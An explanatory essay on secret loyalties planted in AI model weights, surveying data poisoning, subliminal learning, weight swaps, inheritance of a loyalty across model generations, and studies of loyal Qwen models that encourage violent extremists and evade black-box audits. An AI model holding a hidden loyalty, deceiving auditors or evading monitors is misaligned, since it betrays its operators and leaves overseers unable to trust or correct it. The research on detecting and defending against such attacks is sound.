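# Hidden loyalties in model weights as a developer's secret veto over AI enforcers

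## What a hidden loyalty is and why running the model yourself may not remove it

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model to make it advance a particular actor's interests, without telling the people who run, check or use the model. Researchers mostly call this a "secret loyalty", and use "principal" for the person, company or state that benefits. The subject is part of the wider field of AI integrity, which deals with secret or unauthorised changes to how a model behaves. Hidden loyalties become a political matter once governments give AI models coercive work, such as policing, guard duty, surveillance and the use of weapons. An AI system that does such work for a ruler or a state is an AI enforcer.

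Rulers have always needed other people for that work. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. Their reluctance to follow unlawful orders has long been a check on power. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check by letting a ruler replace them with systems that obey only him.

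Suppose a ruler obtains a capable model, copies its files onto computers in his own ministry, cuts their connection to the outside and lets the model direct cameras, patrols and drones. This is a self-hosted model, meaning its operator runs it on his own hardware, out of the developer's reach. The ruler no longer needs the policeman's consent, but it is less clear whether he still needs the developer's.

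### Open objections and a concealed one

A developer that dislikes what a customer does with its model can object openly. It can forbid certain purposes in its terms of use and train the model to refuse certain requests from anyone. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also cut off access.

A 2026 dispute in the United States concerned these powers. In negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* quotes a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic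 could disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour, before or during a military operation if the company felt that someone was crossing its red lines. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, had a different objection, to policy preferences "baked into the model", as The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports.

The courts have not settled the matter. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, a federal judge sided with Anthropic and called the government's conduct retaliation. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has since urged that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

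If a ministry runs the model on its own disconnected machines, the developer cannot interfere with it during a war. The fear in the court filing then largely goes away, at least as long as the ministry installs no updates. Michael's complaint remains, because the files include whatever training put into the model. The operator knows about a published refusal and can test for it, ask for a version without it, or try to train it away, but he has no particular reason to look for a concealed disposition.

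This is what makes a covert veto conceivable: a concealed power to make an AI enforcer refuse, fail or change sides. Its holder would need no line into the ruler's computers after delivery. (A veto of which the ruler knows nothing cannot frighten him in advance, which limits its use, but it could still stop him when he acts.)

### What the files contain

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input such as text or an image into an output through many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and passes on a value. Today's language models have billions of weights, as TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* explains, and together they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers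 release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers set a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. The weights start as more or less arbitrary numbers. In pretraining, the developer's computers feed the model an enormous body of text and make it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error, the derivative shows how the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small step size. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure, usually on the same weights, with a much smaller and more selective set of examples to give the model a manner, a skill or a set of refusals.

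A finished weight is therefore the sum of many small corrections, and nothing in the sum shows which example caused which part of it. This is the main difference from ordinary software, where a programmer writes explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that when someone poisons the training data, meaning they add examples to plant a behaviour, the behaviour becomes part of what the model has learned and the examples leave "no obvious fingerprints". According to a summary of a Military.com article on the Czech site natoaktual.cz, the hidden behaviour may likewise be spread through the whole model rather than contained in a separate piece of malicious code.

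A model's weights and code give no external sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or carry out a launch order that it was supposed to refuse. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, where inspectors used neutron signatures to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, but they have yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts. Inspection still has some use, but an operator cannot open the file and read what the model will do, as they might with a short program.

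### Backdoors

The simplest way to hide a behaviour is to make it conditional. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it identifies a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. A trigger can also be as ordinary as a change of date, according to Microsoft researchers quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

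Testing can miss a hidden loyalty because the model behaves normally unless the evaluator happens to present the trigger. Even a thousand normal answers are little evidence of how it would respond to that trigger. The planter also risks discovery, because the behaviour may misfire, appearing when the trigger is absent, and mechanics would notice a drone that occasionally ignored ordinary targets.

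A model's behaviour counts as a loyalty only if it benefits someone. A backdoor doesn't have to benefit anyone. For example, a prankster could plant one that makes a model answer in verse.

### The definition and its two axes

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone must have caused this intentionally.

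The extra condition matters for AI enforcers because, without it, a model that had drifted into favouring its maker would count as secretly loyal even if nobody at the company had planned or noticed it. Nobody could use such a quirk as a veto, because the holder of a veto has to know it exists. The holder need not be the company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) counts the developer among the parties from whom a loyalty may be concealed, so an employee could have a veto that neither the employer nor the ruler knows about.

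The definition covers quite different models, which Kwon and colleagues sort along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty. It runs from a narrow trigger set by the attacker to the model continuously judging from context when to act on the loyalty. Action breadth is how freely the model can act for its principal, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model chooses.

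A password that produces a single fixed result is narrow in both its trigger and its effect. For example, a guard system might receive a certain phrase and from then on report the perimeter as clear, whatever the cameras show. The model needs no representation of whom this helps. Technically it is an ordinary backdoor, and it counts as a loyalty only because the person who planted it, or that person's employer, gains from it.

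A loyalty can also depend on a political situation. Suppose a model is ordered to plan the arrest of a parliament's members and begins to cause delays, such as a wrong address or a warrant that needs another signature. It must recognise what is going on without a trigger phrase, and it has some choice in how to obstruct the arrests. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an earlier essay by Banerjee (2025), describes such a case, in which a model notices that it is working in a US government environment and introduces subtle bugs. The small Qwen models that Lamerton and Roger deliberately made loyal in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also belong in this middle region.

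A model at the far end of both axes examines every task for a chance to help its principal and decides for itself how to act. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat. They wrote in 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but might acquire these in the near future. They add that planting a simple loyalty and planting a sophisticated one may be technically the same, and that the difference is the ability of the model that receives the poisoned data.

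A loyalty can be narrow on one axis and broad on the other. A model might act in any way that serves its principal, but only after it receives a password, which is narrow activation with broad action. Another model might slant every report about one politician in the same way, which is broad activation with narrow action. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one axis.

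The range of actions a hidden loyalty must cover, or its action breadth, depends on what the veto holder wants. Making an enforcer fail takes little breadth, since one wrong output at the right moment may be enough. Making it change sides takes much more, because the model would have to work out what the principal wants in a siege or a riot that no training example described. Running the model on a closed network makes it harder to activate the loyalty with a password, because the ruler controls most of the ways to send one in. But isolation doesn't block triggers that reach the model through its ordinary inputs, such as a date, a sign in front of a drone's camera, or an order to arrest a parliament.

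### Disclosed loyalty, bias and accident

A loyalty can be in a model's weights without being secret. For example, a developer may write into its model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, that the model is to give one party's instructions priority. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to evade such oversight and need technical remedies. The quarrel over Claude illustrates their point about overt loyalties. Michael objected to preferences in the model itself, but he knew about them, and the Pentagon could take them into account in its purchasing decisions.

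Bias is harder to distinguish from a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne treat a systematic political slant as the least worrying kind of tampering, because it shows up consistently and an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics. But a slant can also depend on who is asking. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five models that write code, four of them Chinese, and varied whom the user appeared to work for. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder introduced roughly 130 percent more vulnerabilities for such a user than for a neutral one. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all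 five models, including the American one.

Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and it links the pattern to training data under Chinese information controls and to the methods developers use to steer responses. That caution seems right, because a backdoor has to be deliberate and counting flaws cannot establish intent. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples of a backdoor is a model that detects a US government codebase and adds subtle vulnerabilities, which from the outside would look much like Qwen3-Coder's result.

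Goals can also arise in training without anyone choosing them. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend. Banerjee mentions an experiment in which models fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Nobody benefits from such a model or holds a password to it. Kwon and colleagues see an advantage for defenders in the fact that a planted loyalty, unlike an accidental goal, must serve a specific principal. Banerjee's rough estimate is about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones if all technical insiders at the leading companies are included. An auditor can work through a list of that length, but no comparable list exists for accidental goals.

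The boundary between planted loyalties and accidental misalignment is not completely sharp, because an attempt to plant a loyalty can go wrong. In Banerjee's example, an attacker tries to train in a narrow loyalty to Kim Jong Un but gets a model that supports authoritarian regimes in general. That misalignment is accidental and probably easy to notice. Banerjee finds little evidence so far that this difficulty will stop anyone.

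### Where the worry comes from

Much of the current concern goes back to Forethought's April 2025 report on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The report names three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where a leader openly has an AI workforce built to obey him rather than the law. The second is secret loyalty, where the systems appear to serve the institution but work for someone else, "like a human spy". The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

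Openly obedient AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems can reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient AI researchers could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, without any human colleague taking part. Someone with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to hide a loyalty from auditors who have only weaker ones.

According to Forethought's report, all three factors depend on AI much more capable than that of 2025, and the deception that people could train into models at that time was basic and easy to discover. The report nevertheless led to experiments. Lamerton and Roger cite it as the source of the threat they set out to reproduce, and the essay *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* says it appeared while Formation Research was looking for a problem to work on.

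The report is about coups, in which the principal takes power. A covert veto would use the same mechanism for the smaller purpose of withholding force from someone who already commands it. The ruler's enforcers would combine the first two risk factors. He orders machines that are loyal to him alone, and gets machines that pass his loyalty tests but answer to somebody else. According to the report, that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. The report also warns that checking the model at purchase could be too late if the company's internal systems were already disloyal and had helped prepare the model for its tests.

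## Who could plant a loyalty, and at which stage of a model's making

Many people besides a company executive could plant a loyalty in a model before a ministry copies it onto its own machines. The developer gathers text from the web, pretrains and fine-tunes the model, stores the finished weights, and then sells or publishes them. Different people have access at each stage, and their changes leave different records.

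### Web text and pretraining

Anyone can put text on the web where a developer's software may collect it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text planted a weakness that let users get around the model's safety rules. Pliny needed no access to the company. But an outsider cannot control whether the text passes the company's filters, whether the company selects it for training, or what effect it then has. If the company keeps a copy of the data, the text stays in it, but such a dataset can run to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and somebody would need a reason to look for it.

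*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion to model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. One hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

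The planted behaviour was very simple. The model wrote gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, exp(−average log *p*), where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token of a text. Gibberish is improbable, so its perplexity is high. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

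A loyalty requires much more of a model than writing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, because the model has to recognise a political situation, identify its principal and choose among actions. To write gibberish, it only has to link one phrase to one kind of output, so the behaviour is narrow in both activation breadth and action breadth. It would still be a crude form of veto, because an AI enforcer that produces gibberish at the right moment has failed.

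The study does not show that such a backdoor would reach a customer, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

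Banerjee and Aarne extend the finding to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training text. They assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens must reach the training run. If a filter catches a fraction *f* of the poison, the attacker has to plant 287,000 / (1 − *f*) tokens. A filter that catches 99.9 percent raises the requirement to 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the data. Even a very good filter would therefore help little if the finding held at this size, but nobody has shown that it does. The hypothetical model is almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

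The company's own engineers are better placed than an outsider to plant a loyalty, because they can study the filters and change the dataset directly. Unless the company logs every change to its data, there may be no record of who changed what.

### Fine-tuning, and data that looks innocent

Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes someone inside the company or at a firm that supplies the examples. Users are a partial exception when a company trains on their ratings of the model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

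A small number of poisoned examples is enough here as well. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

An ordinary backdoor of this kind leaves its trigger in the training examples, where a careful reader could find it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, weakens that protection. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original result. A teacher model, instructed to prefer owls, writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, although owls appear nowhere in its training data.

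The usual explanation is that the two models started with the same weights. The teacher's preference very slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved, so the student acquires the preference too. The same adjustments need not have that effect in an unrelated model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

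In later experiments, the effect weakened as the teacher and student became less closely related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairings of small models and counted a run as a success when the student favoured the target animal more than every control model did. Among successful runs with models of 160 million weights, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model. It was 6 points when they had the same starting weights but had read their pretraining text in a different order, and 0.8 points when the starting weights differed too.

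Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals alone. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait by fine-tuning all the weights, so the claim does not hold for every model. But Nief and colleagues also found that the trait mostly vanished when the student's standing instructions differed from those used in training. One Qwen student named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers with its training instructions and in about 13 percent with none, against a baseline of about 9 percent. A ministry would presumably write its own instructions, so this is a poor way to plant a veto unless someone can make the effect more robust.

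A preference for an animal is also very different from a loyalty. In the nearest test so far, Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained a student model only on number sequences from this teacher, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. So a condition and a response can pass together, though only partly, through data that contains neither. They mention secret loyalties as a reason for the work but did not test one, because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably.

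Subliminal learning suits someone who has the model itself or a close relative of it. For a closed model, that mostly means insiders, but anyone can obtain an open-weight model. A company that kept every training example may still learn nothing from reading them unless it also recorded which model wrote them. Later work reports that poisoned examples can survive data filters more generally.

### Stored weights and release

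Someone with write access to the company's stored copy of the finished weights could edit them directly or replace the approved model with one they had trained separately. Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), thinks that swapping a widely used model for a loyal one is probably the easiest route wherever a company does not reliably prevent it. He suspects that the leading companies do not reliably prevent it today. The replacement would not have gone through the company's audits, so its loyalty would not need to be well hidden.

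A swap should be easy to detect with a checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the number. If the company recorded the approved model's checksum, the customer can detect a replacement by comparing it with the delivered model's checksum. This comparison cannot detect a loyalty that was already in the approved weights.

After an open-weight model is released, a third party can also download the weights, fine-tune a loyalty into them and upload the result as a convenient version of the original. The third party needs no access to the developer, and the developer has no record of the change. The checksum will differ from the developer's, but so will that of any honest modification, such as a version compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A ministry that wanted the compressed version would have to trust whoever made it.

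### Comparing the possible planters

Someone who re-uploads a model has complete control over his copy but reaches only the people who download it from him, so a state that gets its weights directly from the developer avoids him. People working through the company can make changes that reach every customer, but colleagues and records make it harder for them to do so.

A single engineer may have direct access to the training code, the data and the weights, and attracts less attention than an executive who suddenly takes an interest in them. The engineer also risks prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne write that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but they know of no case testing whether computer-crime law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

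A chief executive faces weaker checks. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They may also know which government is buying the model and for what purpose. But a chief executive is unlikely to train the model personally, and so needs either accomplices, who may talk, or an AI system that can do the work.

A foreign intelligence service with an agent inside the developer combines an engineer's access with money, specialist staff and hacking tools. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, restrained mainly by the diplomatic damage of exposure and the risk of retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, though the two groups overlap when a service recruits an employee.

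If someone other than the company's leadership plants the loyalty, they may be deceiving both the developer and its customer, so even the developer's honest assurances would give the customer little reason to trust the model.

### Three conditions for a loyalty to matter

Getting poisoned data into a model does not guarantee a useful loyalty. According to Banerjee, a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions all hold. First, training must produce the loyalty the principal intends, which requires the model to understand the goal and apply it correctly in new situations. Second, the loyalty must stay hidden from the developer and other legitimate overseers. Third, the model must be in a position to cause such harm, which depends on both its ability and where people deploy it.

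The main reason to doubt the first condition is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour, as researchers saw in the insecure-code experiment. If training on a planter's examples had a similar effect, the model's behaviour would show that something was wrong long before the model served its principal.

Banerjee nevertheless thinks the first condition is met or nearly so. He cites two experiments with planted loyalties, one of them Lamerton and Roger's, in which the loyalty worked as intended and did not affect other behaviour. Souly and colleagues' simple backdoors were also precise, and did not activate when a phrase merely resembled the trigger. This is decent evidence for narrow loyalties. It is weaker for a loyalty that allows a wide choice of actions, because researchers have a poor understanding of how models generalise to new situations.

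Banerjee is least certain about the second condition, concealment. A human agent can keep his thoughts to himself, but a company can read much of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and can deny the model any private channel. Banerjee doubts this advantage will last as models become more capable.

Banerjee's third condition requires one of three abilities, which are automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and meaningful control of robots and other physical systems. He expects physical control to take longer than automated research. But a ruler who builds an AI enforcer gives the model that control by connecting it to cameras, doors and weapons. A veto also requires less than a seizure of power, because the loyal model only has to interfere with one operation and already has a place in the chain of command.

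### Passing a loyalty to the next model

Someone who planted a loyalty separately in every generation of models would risk detection each time. A loyal model that helps build its successor could plant the loyalty instead. The Forethought note describes three attacks that could start such a chain. Davidson thinks all three could be catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

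In one attack, the model needs no password and pursues a hidden goal all the time, using its full understanding of its situation. If such a model carries out nearly all of a company's research, it can tamper with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. In a second attack, the loyalty is dormant until the model sees a password. An insider introduces the password after deployment, and copies that have seen it pass it to other running copies until enough are active to influence the next training run.

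In the remaining attack, the first model has no loyalty, but a password removes its refusals so that it helps with any instructions that follow. The insider then uses it to plant a loyalty in a future model. Davidson finds this attack much less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

A model that does AI research has several opportunities to pass a loyalty on to its successor, because it may write training code, generate and filter data, or judge the answers the successor learns from. Subliminal learning is probably a weak channel between generations. If the successor starts from new weights, it is no longer closely related to the earlier model, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that little would transfer. Dubiński and colleagues' student models also acquired traits less strongly than their teachers had them, so a loyalty passed on only in this way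 might fade. Deliberate tampering by a capable model would not have that limitation. A ministry's disconnected copy would not change, but the next model the ministry bought could have the inherited loyalty.

Banerjee expects anyone planting a loyalty to rely on automated AI researchers from the start. He thinks a lone insider probably couldn't train one in without substantial AI help, and that the obvious course is to give the task to the company's own automated researcher. Lamerton and Roger have made small models narrowly loyal, so the difficulty presumably lies in planting a more sophisticated loyalty in a large model without colleagues noticing.

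That help is quickly becoming available. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures that the companies have published about themselves. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved. It also wrote more than 90 percent of the code that the company adopted. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. Humans still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential decisions. An insider therefore could not yet count on handing the whole project to AI unnoticed, but a shortage of skilled labour protects the companies less than it did at the start of the year.

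Banerjee thinks this dependence on AI also makes a defence possible, because the insider has to tell the automated researcher what to do in fairly plain language. A company can therefore monitor what its staff ask for instead of trying to follow everything its AI agents do. Most of that monitoring is automated too. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Automated monitors might still catch an incriminating request, unless the person making it has the authority to override them.

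## The first deliberately loyal models and how black-box audits fared

Earlier experiments mostly planted simpler behaviours than loyalty, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published what they call the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They then tried to find the loyalty with black-box audits, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs. A ministry that had bought a model could run such tests without understanding how it works inside.

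### The planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of chat models that Alibaba released in 2024, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They made the models loyal to a politician whom the paper calls A. When a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help A, the model encourages the user to act, even violently, and may suggest steps. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. For example, it gives a supporter of A who merely feels helpless advice about lawful campaigning, and it refuses to help an extremist who supports a different politician.

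The model activates this loyalty without a password, by judging over several turns of conversation how extreme the user is and whom the user's plans would benefit. Its activation breadth is therefore larger than that of a simple backdoor. Its action breadth is still small because the researchers fixed the kind of help in advance.

A model trained only on conversations in which the loyalty should appear could have reproduced them all by following a cruder rule, such as encouraging anyone who talks about A and violence. The researchers therefore added near misses, conversations in which one element was wrong, either the user's views or the politician, and the model responded as a normal assistant would. To see what the near misses contributed, they also trained a 7-billion-weight model without them.

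That model activated in 77 percent of the conversations where it should have. But it also activated in 39 of 100 conversations where the extremist was hostile to A, in 19 of 100 about other politicians, and in 5 of 100 where the user had no extreme views. Among the other politicians, misfires were most common for those who resembled A. The model activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another. It seems to have learned to respond to extreme talk about A and people like him, whether or not it favoured A. An enforcer that behaved this way would help its principal's attackers as well as his supporters. Banerjee's Kim Jong Un example involves much the same problem.

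The three models trained on near misses were far more precise. Each activated in about 70 percent of the right conversations. They behaved normally in 97.5 to 98.5 percent of conversations with the wrong situation (activation selectivity), which is three to five misfires in 200, and in 99 to 100 percent of conversations about the wrong politician (principal selectivity).

The loyalty also barely changed the models' everyday conversation. Lamerton and Roger measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. Identical models score zero. On real chats between people and ChatGPT, the loyal models diverged from the originals by roughly 0.003 or 0.004, so an operator who compared the two on routine work would notice nothing.

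Another language model classified whether each conversation showed the loyalty. The researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the model had wrongly reported a loyalty, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than the reported ones. The earlier forum version of the paper gave activation rates of 85 to 93 percent, and an activation selectivity of only 73 to 85 percent for the models with near misses. The percentages evidently depend a good deal on the experimental setup, but near misses helped in both versions.

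### How much harder this is than planting a password

For comparison, the researchers used the same fine-tuning method to plant an ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model, training it to answer a fixed trigger sentence with a fixed declaration about A. The backdoor went from rarely working to nearly always working between 640 and 832 training samples, and reached 100 percent by 896. The loyalty needed the whole training file of about 60,000 samples to reach 70 to 77 percent.

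Limiting even the simple backdoor to inputs that contained the trigger took more training than planting it. After about 1,000 samples, the model still gave the planted answer to 21 percent of inputs without the trigger. That rate fell to 1 percent only after 16,000 samples. If someone had stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked, its frequent misfires would have exposed it.

Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap between the backdoor and the loyalty to the complexity of the behaviour, which seems reasonable because the method and the model were the same. Needing more examples probably would not stop an insider, since the researchers used synthetic conversations and a language model can write 60,000 of those cheaply. But a loyalty requires many more suspicious training examples than a password does, so a defender has more to find.

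### Five levels of auditor knowledge

An audit's success depends on what the auditor already suspects, so the researchers repeated each test at five levels of knowledge. An auditor at level 3 knows when the loyalty activates but not whom it serves, and an auditor at level 4 knows the reverse. Lamerton and Roger call level 5 the ceiling and consider it unrealistic, because an auditor at that level already knows the answer.

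A ministry that distrusts its supplier would start at level 2. It could reach level 4 by correctly guessing the principal, and the developer's chief executive would be an obvious first guess.

The researchers first used five static techniques, in which the auditor prepares the opening in advance and doesn't adapt it to the model's answers. The simplest is interrogation, or asking the model whom it serves. In a prefill attack, the auditor starts the model's reply with the first words of an admission, and the model has to continue from there. A scratchpad prefill does the same in what looks like the model's private notes. In base-model generation, the auditor removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text as it did in pretraining instead of answering as an assistant. With model-completed user turns, the model also writes the user's side of the conversation, so it ends up questioning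 itself.

Each technique got 30 attempts on each model at each level. A language model flagged possible admissions, and the researchers read every flagged answer. They counted an answer only if it named A, described the right activation condition, and described or showed the right behaviour. The table covers the three models with near misses and the one without.

| Level | What the auditor knows | All static techniques together, by model | Best single technique on any model |
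|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 3–6% | 17% |
| 5 | Everything | 5–17% | 33% |

At the first three levels, 1,800 attempts on these four models produced no correct admission. Knowing the activation condition didn't help, but knowing a name helped a little. The few admissions at level 4 probably come from the training and not simply from repeating the name, because the untrained Qwen models were given the same questions, with the same name, and never gave a matching account.

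The percentages in the table are per attempt, and an auditor can easily make many attempts. If each one succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 4 percent and 100 attempts, that chance is about 98 percent. The attempts would not be fully independent, since many would use similar questions, but a persistent auditor with the right name would still quite likely uncover the loyalty in one of these models eventually.

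Recognising a true confession would be harder. The researchers, who knew the right answer, upheld only 71 of the 106 responses that the judge flagged. When asked leading questions, models readily invent loyalties they were never given. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a different method. When the prompt forbade a model to deny having a goal, an auditor without inside knowledge rarely concluded that a clean model had none. A ministry might therefore collect confessions of loyalty to several principals and be unable to tell which, if any, was true.

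Small samples also affected how others have described the result. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that direct interrogation never succeeded, which was true of the forum version, based on ten attempts per combination. A technique that works 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). In the later paper, with 30 attempts, interrogation worked in 7 to 17 percent of cases once the auditor knew the principal.

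Other researchers have since had similar trouble with static techniques. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers, each with a clean counterpart. One, for example, leaves out warnings about obvious dangers. They tried five kinds of prefill and five prompts that recast the model as another character, with 100 answers per model for each. The hidden behaviour appeared about as often in the clean models as in the others. None of these behaviours was a loyalty, but the failure doesn't seem limited to one politician or to Qwen-2.5.

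### Automated audits and the untrained baseline

Static techniques mostly prompt a model to describe its loyalty. A model that learned a behaviour from example conversations may be unable to describe it, so it makes sense to try to provoke the behaviour itself. Lamerton and Roger did this with Petri, an auditing agent developed by Anthropic. Petri takes on a fictional role and holds a long conversation with the model, adjusting its approach in response. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as "concerning" and "facilitating terrorism".

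Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models' scores were largely indistinguishable from those of untrained ones. In the forum version, which used only five conversations each, the untrained models scored at least as badly as the loyal ones at the first two levels. The researchers suspect that the near misses made the loyal models more benign in general. If so, a buyer comparing safety scores might have preferred the model with the hidden loyalty.

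At level 5, where Petri knew both the principal and the activation condition, the scores did separate. The researchers also read these transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 of 20 with the middle one, 8 of 20 with the largest and 14 of 20 with the model that had no near misses. These rates of 40 to 70 percent do not by themselves show that the audit succeeded, because the untrained 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, in which nobody had planted anything, showed the same behaviour in 14 of its 20 conversations.

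The explanation is that the planted behaviour is helping with a request that a model should refuse, and a small model with weak refusals often helps if an angry user keeps pushing. Petri was playing supporters of A, so the help favoured A.

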